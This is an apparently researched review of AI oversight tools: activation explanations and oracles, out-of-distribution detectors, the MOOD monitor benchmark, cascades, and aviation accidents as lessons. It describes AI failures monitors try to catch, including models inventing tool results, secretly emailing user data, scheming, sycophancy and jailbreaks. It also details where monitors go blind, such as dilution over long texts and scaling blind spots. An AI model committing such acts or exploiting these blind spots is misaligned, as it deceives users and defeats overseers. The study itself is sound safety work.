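Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the text the monitored model had read. In the four released NLAs, 76% to 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by that text. A second language model, which saw only the description, still picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

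A claim that the check counts as unsupported may still be true, because the description may correctly report something the model is computing that the text does not mention. But some claims were clearly false. One source text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the description gave three different names, all wrong.

The developers of NLAs had expected the second training stage to reduce confabulation, because removing true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The descriptions also became more informative over the same period.

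These results support Anthropic's advice, as Šekrst and Geld report it, to read NLA descriptions for their themes rather than their individual claims. An overseer may be able to use a description to learn whether a model is thinking about medicine, but any specific drug it names may be wrong.

### Flow-NLA

Lek and colleagues propose changing the reconstructor's task. In the standard method it makes one guess, and the best guess depends only on the average of the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions. But right and left average to zero, so the description doesn't lower the reconstructor's expected error, and the verbaliser gets no reward for a true and useful statement.

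In their method, *Flow-NLA*, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation:

noisy copy = a·h + b·(random noise), with a² + b² = 1

The reconstructor uses the description to work out which part of the noisy copy is noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", the word "horizontal" indicates that the original was "right". The reward adds up the reconstructor's errors over many noise levels, so a description scores better for ruling out possibilities even when their average stays the same.

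| Model | Unsupported claims, standard method | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

A reader's accuracy in classifying the source text from the description barely changed. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification got slightly worse for two of the three models, though this test had only 248 examples.

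Flow-NLA mostly stops unsupported claims from becoming more common during the second stage, but most of them are already present when that stage begins. The first stage is a likely source because it teaches the verbaliser to imitate summaries by an author who could read the text. The verbaliser then has to guess any detail that the activation does not contain. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can still favour unsupported wording.

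### Longer training and training for accuracy

Better reconstruction can also make an NLA less useful for auditing. Bazzani and Mossing trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them during training. Results improved on every test in the first 100 steps, then declined on two tests while reconstruction kept improving.

In one task, Qwen had to answer a maths problem without written working. The researchers checked whether a description of its activation just before the answer named a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formulas. In the other, they checked whether the descriptions revealed which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a passage came from. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such information contributes little to reconstruction, so other content gradually replaces it. A developer who kept training until reconstruction stopped improving would end up with a worse tool for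 these tasks.

The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy directly. For 50 further training steps, a language model scored each description's claims against the source text and its likely continuation. This made checkable claims substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other results. When the researchers used a similar reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For example, the description of the Korean language event no longer named the wrong universities and said only that the setting was probably a university.

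The scoring rules gave no credit and no penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because the judge could not check them. The improvement therefore applies to claims that an overseer could have checked by reading the text, and it may or may not carry over to claims about the inner state.

### Models whose weights have changed

The tests so far used unmodified models on web pages, books, maths problems and chats. They show that false claims are common under ordinary conditions, but they don't show whether false claims become more common under abnormal ones. The best evidence on modified models concerns activation oracles.

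Karvonen and colleagues applied their oracles, without further training, to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never said it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. In another test, the model followed instructions in an encoded part of the prompt, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52%. The secrets never appeared as readable text in the prompts, so the oracle could not have found them by reconstructing the text.

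In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same harmless prompt. It could identify, for example, that the model had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Training the oracle on more kinds of data improved most results, and the full mixture gave the best result for ten of the twelve combinations of model and test.

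These results show real transfer to changed weights and to questions unlike those in training. But an oracle that names the secret word in 21% of cases is wrong about four times out of five. Simpler methods may work just as well. On one of the three secret-keeping tests, the best method using only the model's text outperformed the oracle. Denamganaï cites a larger comparison, AuditBench, in which such methods outperformed activation-reading tools, including oracles, across 56 models with hidden behaviours.

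NLAs have also helped to explain changed behaviour. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English-speaking users in another language. According to Šekrst and Geld, NLA descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as Russian, although nothing in the prompt indicated this. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. The descriptions were useful because the researchers could check them against the data.

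### Blind spots in a retrained oracle

When a model changes, retraining the oracle on the new version can make the oracle worse, as Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret, trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations, and asked the oracles to name the secret words.

| Oracle's training activations | Secret word named correctly |
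|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and were trained only on the word game. For models that refused to discuss the secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The loss was specific to the word. When a model had two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. A probe could still identify the word from the failing oracle's activations, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. Removing the trained correction from layers 18 to 23 of the oracle made the word more probable again.

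A plausible cause is that the secret was present in the activations throughout training but none of the training questions were about it, so the oracle could ignore it without doing worse in training. If so, retraining could make an oracle miss any property that fine-tuning gives a model in all situations, including a harmful one that nobody has noticed. Duan's probes did recover after retraining, but their training examples were labeled for the exact property they were meant to detect.

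The study covers one model and five words, and the secrets were artificial. Its results are still a reason to keep the original oracle alongside a retrained one and compare their answers.

### A broken tool and a misleading hint

In one part of their evaluation, Bazzani and Mossing gave 62 clerical tasks, such as finding a citation or checking a status, to Qwen3-8B. Each task was impossible because a necessary tool was broken or information was missing. They kept the cases in which the model reliably invented a result and did not admit it. An NLA described the activations around the invented text, and a language model judged whether the description suggested that Qwen knew the result was false. Some descriptions did, with phrases such as "mock license records". For transcripts without an invented result, only about 1% of descriptions did.

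The NLA detected more inventions when the researchers averaged the activations over a longer stretch of text, up to the length of the invented passage. Averaging over more text than that diluted the signal, as it does for a probe that averages its scores. The researchers centred the stretch on the invented value, but an overseer would not know where to look. Results also varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare versions of the NLA. An overseer could treat a mention of fabrication in a description as a reason to investigate, but could not treat the lack of one as evidence that the result is genuine.

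The researchers also tested whether a description could explain a mistake. They gave Qwen 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. If Qwen answered the last question wrongly, they removed the mark and asked again to see whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to infer the cause from the NLA's description. Neither longer training nor any change to the NLA improved the judge's results after the first 100 steps. Bazzani and Mossing think the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

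### Measuring confidence in an answer

An overseer could cope with frequent errors if each answer came with a reliable estimate of how likely it was to be right. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledged that their oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared five ways to measure confidence, using four oracles and models fine-tuned to hide one of 20 words. The AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

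| Measure of confidence | AUROC for the four oracles |
|---|---|
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words (*forced choice*) | 0.922–0.959 |
| Share of 20 sampled answers that agree | 0.724–0.887 |
| Probability of the answer the oracle wrote | 0.666–0.905 |
| Probability the oracle gives to the label "very high" confidence | 0.635–0.813 |
| Confidence the oracle writes as a number | 0.404–0.531 |

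The confidence number an oracle writes is not useful for judging whether its answer is correct. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one case, an oracle gave 100% confidence to both a correct answer and an incorrect one, while agreement among sampled answers was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

Forced choice was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and it also made the answers more accurate. With free text, the oracles named the secret word in 22–43% of cases. With forced choice they did so in 53–65%. The method divides the probability of each candidate by the total for all candidates:

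confidence in c = P(c) ÷ [P(c₁) + P(c₂) + … + P(c₂₀)]

Forced choice removes competition from words that cannot be the answer. In an invented example, an oracle gives a probability of 0.04 to the candidate "gold", 0.01 to the other 19 candidates together, and 0.60 to "secret", which is not a candidate. In free text, the oracle would probably write "secret", which is wrong. Forced choice counts only the candidates, so "gold" gets a confidence of 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 80%.

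The same calculation misleads if the right answer is not on the list. Suppose the hidden word is "river", which is unlisted, and the oracle gives it a probability of 0.30. The probabilities for the listed words are unchanged, so forced choice still gives "gold" with 80% confidence. That confidence means only that "gold" is more likely than the other listed words, and it cannot show that the list is incomplete.

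An overseer facing an unforeseen failure is in this position, because nobody will have listed an aim that nobody expected the model to develop. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important one for auditing. They recommend sampling an answer many times and using the agreement among the samples as a measure of confidence, so that the overseer can check the most consistent answers first. A developer who has examples with known answers can adjust the sampling so that agreement matches accuracy. Known answers for five secret words were enough for this, but an unforeseen failure offers no such examples.

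Agreement may also fail to reveal a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva found that their retrained oracles often remained confident while favouring a wrong word. An oracle like that would probably give the same wrong answer in most of the 20 samples, so the overseer would see high agreement. Torrielli and colleagues did not test any of their measures on an oracle retrained in this way.

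## Detecting that a reading is outside its tested range

An overseer usually can't tell from a reading alone whether it is still valid. An *out-of-range detector*, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, can help by estimating how closely the current case resembles familiar ones. In the MOOD benchmark, adding two such detectors to a safety classifier raised the share of unfamiliar failures caught from 31% to 39%. The combination still missed almost all failures of some kinds, and one of the detectors flagged nearly every harmless conversation in Swahili.

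An SAE's reconstruction error can help detect unfamiliar activations. Three more general methods use distance, perplexity and disagreement between monitors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) advises treating distances as signals of familiarity rather than of confidence in an answer. A reading can still be wrong in a familiar case or right in an unfamiliar one.

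### Distance from familiar activations

To measure distance, a developer collects activations from familiar cases and computes their mean, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much the entries vary and how they vary together. The *Mahalanobis distance* of a new activation x is

D = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

If the entries vary independently, calculating the Mahalanobis distance means dividing each entry's difference from its mean by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root.

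Suppose activations have two entries with variances of 4 and 0.25, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A displacement of 4 along the first axis gives a distance of 4 ÷ 2 = 2. The same displacement along the second axis gives 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8. A detector with a threshold of 3 would flag only the second case.

This scaling often helps. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 safe texts with 2,000 toxic ones using embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning. Mahalanobis distance from the safe texts separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.944, while straight-line distance reached 0.733.

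But the scaling can make the detector miss a shift along a direction that already varies a lot. If a probe in the illustration put a weight of 1 on the first entry, the displacement of 4 would change its score by 4 without setting off the detector.

A shift in one direction is even harder to see when an activation has thousands of entries. Suppose an activation has 3,600 entries that vary independently and follow a normal distribution. A familiar activation then has a distance of about √3,600 = 60, and a shift of eight standard deviations along one axis raises this only to √(3,600 + 64), or about 60.5. A typical activation would have to shift by about 14 standard deviations to cross a threshold that flags 1% of familiar ones. Real activations are less regular than this, and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing detectors, lists sensitivity to errors in the covariance and to departures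 from a roughly elliptical shape as the method's main limitation.

Directions that never vary in the familiar data would make the formula divide by zero. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) avoids this by adding a constant, λ, to every variance. With λ = 0.25, the distance of 8 in the illustration falls to 4 ÷ √0.5, or about 5.7. The correction reduces the detector's sensitivity most in the directions where familiar cases vary least.

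A common variant, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance from a broad background collection of text, which lowers the score of text that is merely rare in general. When Ganguly and colleagues applied it to AdvBench, a set of direct requests for harmful help, its AUROC was 0.358, meaning that the harmful requests tended to score as more familiar than the safe prompts.

### Which activations to compare

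A shift that is obvious in one layer can be hard to detect in another. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz et al., 2026) examines image classifiers, including one in which corrupted images largely overlapped with normal ones in the final layer but were clearly separate in layers 4 and 7. The paper's detector compares an image's sparse autoencoder features at several layers with the average features of the predicted class.

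| Unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis distance, AUROC | SAE features from several layers, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.938 | 0.986 |
| SSB-Hard, objects similar to the familiar ones | 0.713 | 0.726 |

Both methods worked much better on images that were obviously unlike the training data. On a second classifier, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.469 on SSB-Hard, slightly worse than guessing. Using more layers sometimes made relative Mahalanobis distance worse.

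Detection also depends on which tokens are used. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), a failure detector for robot models, computes a separate distance for each token position and takes the largest, so averaging cannot hide a few unusual tokens.

### Perplexity and disagreement

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. If pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t after reading the earlier ones, then

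perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n]

A developer can build a detector by training a model to predict familiar conversations, then treating high perplexity on a new conversation as a sign that the conversation is unfamiliar. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the conversation's tokens lower probabilities. For example, a model that gives every token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4.

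Perplexity is an average, so it has the same weakness as a probe that averages its scores. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 tokens, each of which normally has a probability of 1/4. If the probabilities of half of them drop to 1/10, perplexity rises from 4 to 6.3. If the probabilities of only ten drop, but to 1/1,000, perplexity rises to just 4.2.

An *ensemble* is a group of monitors trained separately for the same task. Overseers hope the monitors will agree on familiar cases, where the training data determined the answer, and disagree on unfamiliar ones. They can, for example, take the highest score in the group, so that a single high score can trigger the alarm.

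Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of five monitors has a 60% chance of missing a failure and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.6⁵, or about 8%, of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the chance that all five miss it stays at 60%.

### The MOOD benchmark

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues tested all three methods on their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (May 2026). The main monitor is a *guard model*, a language model fine-tuned to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. It works from the text and isn't an interpretability tool, but the Mahalanobis detector reads the guard model's activations.

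Existing guard models have trained on vast collections of safety data, so testing them on unfamiliar failures would require discovering several new kinds. Developers would then probably train the next generation of models on those failures, and the test would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues instead trained their own guard models on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and held back seven known kinds of failure:

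- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends that a failed tool call worked or that a nonexistent tool exists. In one case it announces a new playlist after the tool has returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a tool. Asked if 17 is prime, it first emails the user's profile and conversation log to someone else.
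- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security holes.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to hide it.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful behaviour.

A language model checked samples of the training data for these failures. It found most kinds in less than 3% of conversations, and Feng and colleagues attribute most of the matches to the language model's mistakes. The exception was controlling behaviour, at 7.8%. The guard model also did best on this kind of failure, which may have been less unfamiliar to it than the others.

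Each monitor's threshold was the score that 1% of familiar safe conversations exceeded. There were 2,160 of these, so the threshold depended on only about 22 conversations. To add a detector, the researchers used a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

Here λ is the detector's weight, unrelated to the constant added to the variances. Its value is the largest that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, and no unfamiliar failures were used to set it. The table shows recall for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B.

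| Unsafe conversations | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
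| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Mean of the seven unfamiliar kinds | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages of 38.8% for the guard alone and 45.7% with both detectors. These averages include the familiar kinds of failure, so they overstate performance on unfamiliar ones, but the gain from using both detectors is similar when the familiar kinds are excluded.

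An ensemble of five guard models caught 29.5% of the unfamiliar failures, slightly fewer than a single guard model did, because the five models' scores were highly correlated.

Perplexity helped detect sycophancy, where flattering words appear throughout the reply, but not tool deception, where only a few tokens are unusual. Adding it to the Mahalanobis detector reduced recall on hidden tool calls from 8.5% to 2.2%.

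The Mahalanobis detector used the guard model's activation at the last token. When the researchers averaged activations over all tokens instead, mean recall on the unfamiliar kinds was 31.9%, barely better than with no detector. They also plotted the activations of a larger guard model and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies lay along the same line, so distance added little. Conversations with tool deception or insecure code lay farther away and had the largest relative gains, but their recall started near zero. A very low guard score can cancel out a large distance in a weighted sum, which may have helped limit these gains.

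The gain varied with the model and the threshold. Adding both detectors raised average recall on the unfamiliar kinds by 6.0 to 8.5 percentage points in five of six guard models, but by only 0.4 points in the sixth, which was based on Gemma 2 27B. With both detectors, a model with 1.5 billion parameters slightly outperformed a guard model with 32 billion and no detector (29.9% versus 28.5%). When the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 0.5%, the two detectors added less than two points to the 9B model's average recall.

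### False alarms on harmless novelty

The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar conversations. To test harmless but unfamiliar ones, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili.

| Monitor | Unfamiliar failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
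| With both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| With a language model's rating of its own certainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | about 38% | 7.6% |

The combined score with Mahalanobis distance ranked nearly all the harmless Swahili conversations as more suspicious than most of the conversations in which an assistant lied about its tools. The method that asks a language model how certain it is about its judgement raised recall less than the other detectors, but had far fewer false alarms. But it was unreliable across models, and slightly reduced the recall of the smallest Qwen guard model.

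Even a small amount of unfamiliar traffic can produce many false alarms. If 1,000 of 100,000 harmless conversations were in Swahili, the monitor that uses Mahalanobis distance would flag about 984 of the Swahili conversations and about 990 of the other 99,000.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut the rate to 7.6%. The two-axis illustration shows how so few examples can do this. Suppose the detector was fitted to 1,000 activations, and the developer adds 20 that lie about 4 units away along the narrow axis. The variance along that axis rises from 0.25 to about 0.56, so the distance of a similar new activation falls from 8 to about 5.3.

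However, the change makes every activation shifted in that direction look more familiar, including any from harmful conversations. MOOD contains no unsafe Swahili conversations, so it cannot be used to test whether the repaired detector would miss them. The repair also requires someone to notice the false alarms, check that they are harmless and repeat the process for each new kind of harmless input. Even after the repair, the false-alarm rate is more than seven times the intended 1%.

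Ganguly and colleagues rely even more on unfamiliarity. Their system, T3, learns from about 40,000 safe English prompts and treats any large departure from them as a possible threat. On one benchmark, its AUROC for detecting toxic text was about 0.98 in each of 14 languages. But the safe prompts in that test came from the same English collection as the training data, so the result doesn't show how often T3 would flag a harmless prompt in Japanese. The Swahili result is a reason to test this before using such a system.

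### More varied training data

A guard model trained on more kinds of failure might recognise new ones without a separate detector. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the held-back failures to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

Some of the seven kinds of failure resemble each other, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Training on missing tools, for example, helps with hidden tool calls. The researchers compared two arrangements. In the *union*, they trained separate guard models, each with one additional kind of failure, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. In *all-but-one*, they trained a single guard model on all six other kinds. Both arrangements benefit from training on similar failures, so a clear advantage for all-but-one would suggest that variety itself helps.

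| Failure tested | Original guard | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Varied data clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls but made little or no difference elsewhere. Only the benefit for scheming appeared in all six guard models. In the largest Qwen model, all-but-one caught 0.5% of hidden tool calls, while the union caught 3.9%. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

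The comparison somewhat favors the union over all-but-one, because each of the union's six guard models has its own 1% allowance for false positives, and together they could flag up to 6% of familiar safe conversations. Mean recall for all-but-one was 51.8%, well above the 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors, though some of that advantage comes from similar failures in the training data. A developer who can collect more kinds of failure should probably do so first, but neither approach did much to detect insecure code.

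### Passing uncertain cases to a second model

A *cascade* uses a cheap monitor for most cases and an expensive one for the rest. Kramár and colleagues built one from a Gemini probe and a language model, using two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

| Probe score | Decision |
|---|---|
| τ₁ or lower | Treat as harmless |
| Between τ₁ and τ₂ | Let the language model decide |
| τ₂ or higher | Flag as an attack |

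Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than using either alone. They also report a cascade with a lower error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the cost saving. Passing on more than the best share of cases increased the error, because Flash makes mistakes too.

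The cascade can correct a probe that is uncertain, but not one that is confidently wrong. Its recall is

share of attacks at or above τ₂ + (share between τ₁ and τ₂ × the language model's recall on them)

If 90% of some new kind of attack scores below τ₁, the cascade can catch at most 10% of those attacks, even with a perfect language model. Dilution in long texts can lower scores in this way. In the earlier invented example, 900,000 harmless tokens pulled the mean score of a harmful text down to about −1. With thresholds of −0.5 and +0.5, the cascade would treat that text as harmless without passing it to the language model. A middling score indicates that a case is close to the probe's decision boundary, which is different from being unfamiliar.

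Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026), in *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, observed this problem in image classifiers. Their cascade accepted a small model's answer if that model's confidence was at least 0.7 and otherwise passed the image to a larger model. On normal images from the ten-class CIFAR-10 set, it passed on 50.5% of images and was right 92.2% of the time. When the images gradually deteriorated over a sequence of frames, accuracy fell to 80–85%, yet the cascade passed on only 34–39% of them. Its answers also changed less often from frame to frame, so the system would have looked more stable as it became less accurate.

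A cascade could instead pass on unfamiliar cases, whatever the first monitor's score. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses a similar method for physical systems, choosing between a learned controller and a second one based on Mahalanobis distance. Such a cascade would also make false alarms less disruptive, because a harmless Swahili conversation would get a second check rather than being blocked. It would not help with unfamiliar cases that the detector misses, such as most of the insecure code in MOOD.

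The second model also has to work on the cases it receives. Mitra and colleagues found that severe noise reduced both models' accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, to about 10% or less, so passing a case to the larger model no longer helped.

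## How people respond to misleading indicators

A warning that a reading is out of range helps only if the overseer notices it, believes it and knows what to do next. Two accidents show how trained operators can misread an indicator that is working as designed. In experiments where people made decisions with an AI model's help, interactive explanations did not improve the decisions, and advance warnings about the model's limits had small and inconsistent effects. A display that distinguishes "no valid reading" from "nothing found" would remove one source of error, but none of these experiments measured its benefit.

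### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The valve's light in the control room showed only whether a signal to open was being sent, so it went out when the signal stopped, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

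The light was a *proxy*, meaning it showed one quantity that usually matches another. It could be wrong only when the valve failed to obey its signal, which was when the operators most needed to know the valve's position. A deception probe that detects the instruction to lie, rather than the lie itself, has the same weakness.

### Air France 447: one fault, many readings

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic with 228 people on board. In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the BEA, France's air-accident investigation agency, traces the start of the accident to ice crystals. These probably blocked the Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. The aeroplane calculates its airspeed from that pressure. It hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speed readings went wrong.

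The investigators give an example of what such a blockage does to an A330 in cruise.

| Quantity | True value | Indicated value |
|---|---|---|
| Mach number (speed relative to sound) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Airspeed | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Altitude | 35,000 ft | about 34,700 ft |
| Outside temperature | −54°C | −31°C |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

All five values are wrong for the same reason, so agreement among them would not be evidence that any is right. The same applies to several AI monitors that read the same activation. The wind value is the most useful because it is absurd. The aeroplane calculates it by comparing the faulty airspeed with its speed over the ground, which does not depend on the probes. Comparing readings with an independent measurement can expose an error they share.

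The computers on flight 447 detected the airspeed fault. They receive three airspeed measurements and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, they discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, they reject both. They also treat a fall of more than 30 knots in one second as a fault. During the flight, the autopilot disconnected and the controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.

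The aeroplane had, in effect, a working out-of-range detector, but the crew did not see its result in a usable form. Their screen showed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but not that the computers had rejected the airspeeds. The copilots noticed that they had lost their speed indications but did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which gives fixed values for pitch and engine thrust and so does not rely on the faulty measurement.

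### When the stall warning fell silent

An aeroplane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose, which reduces this *angle of attack*. In the control mode that flight 447 had entered, a loud warning sounds when the angle exceeds a threshold. But the sensors that measure the angle need enough airflow to work. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle readings as invalid and turns the warning off, mainly to prevent false alarms.

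| Measured airspeeds | Angle of attack | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| At least one is 60 knots or more | Below the threshold | Silent |
| At least one is 60 knots or more | Above the threshold | Sounds |
| All are below 60 knots | Any | Silent |

Silence could therefore mean either that the angle of attack was safe or that the system had no valid measurement of it. The pilots had no direct display of the angle to check which was true.

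The rule also reversed the feedback on the pilots' actions. Late in the flight, the aeroplane was falling at an angle of attack of about 40°. When the pilot at the controls pushed the nose down, as he should have, the angle decreased, its measurement became valid again and the warning sounded. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up. The angle then increased, the measured speed dropped and the warning stopped. Anyone judging by the warning alone would have concluded that pulling up was helping.

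This reversal explains only part of the accident, because the BEA considers that by then it was doubtless too late to recover. Flying magazine reported that the warning had earlier sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and that neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot applied full thrust, probably in response to the warning, but he also seems to have feared that the aeroplane was flying too fast.

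The 60-knot rule may also have contributed to his disbelief. The first stall warning came a few seconds after the controls changed mode. It should have lasted several seconds, but it stopped early because measured speeds had briefly dropped below 60 knots. The investigators think such short bursts may have made the crew doubt the warning. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped. Its later starts and stops made the situation harder for him to analyse.

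The *flight director*, a pair of bars that show the pilot how to steer, probably also made things worse. The bars disappeared when the speed data became inconsistent and came back automatically when the data met the system's conditions again. The BEA points out that this made them more credible, since bars that vanish when the data are bad seem trustworthy whenever they are visible. They may have encouraged the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5° up, when he needed to lower it to recover from the stall, but it is uncertain whether he followed them.

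A monitor that hides SAE features when reconstruction is poor could have a similar effect. An overseer may trust the features it still shows more because it hides others, even though their labels can be wrong when reconstruction is good.

### The aeroplane on the controller's screen

The same accident includes a close parallel to the relief-valve light. Flight 447 was due to enter airspace controlled from Dakar, but the controller there had no flight plan for it. He created one, and his system generated a virtual flight that followed the planned route. He had no radio contact with the aeroplane, and its attempts to connect to his system by data link had failed.

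At 3:41, almost an hour and a half after the crash, the screen still showed the flight as a green square, which meant that the controller had accepted a flight plan. An aeroplane that was transmitting its position appeared as a solid triangle. Only the symbol distinguished a plan from a measured position, and the controller had to remember what it meant.

Soon after 4:00, a controller in Cape Verde asked when the flight would reach the edge of the Dakar region. The Dakar controller confirmed an estimate of 3:45, which had already passed. The first formal alert came at 8:22. The BEA concludes that controllers treated the silence as normal because radio contact in the region was often poor. Even with the better symbol, nothing prompted the controller to act when the real position was missing.

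### Automation bias and alarm fatigue

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) divides the resulting errors into *commission errors*, where a person follows a wrong recommendation, and *omission errors*, where a person misses an important event because the system did not flag it. An overseer who skips a check because of an invalid quiet reading makes an omission error. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this bias.

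*Alarm fatigue* works in the other direction: after many false or unimportant alarms, people respond late or not at all. It can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive monitor. If the overseer cannot tell true alarms from false ones without investigating them, then

share of bad cases caught = recall × share of alarms investigated

Suppose a monitor flags 80% of bad cases and the overseer investigates 90% of its alarms. Together they catch 72% of bad cases. Lowering the monitor's threshold lets it flag 95% of bad cases, but the extra false alarms lead the overseer to investigate only half of all alarms, so together they catch 47.5%.

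People can also lose faith in an alarm that they rarely hear. The BEA compared crews' statements and reports from 17 earlier incidents that involved similar speed faults. The crews noticed the stall warning, but it surprised them, and many thought it did not fit the situation. They rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots almost never encountered the stall warning in training, and at high altitude turbulence can trigger it briefly when there is no real danger. The little experience they had could therefore teach them that the warning was unreliable.

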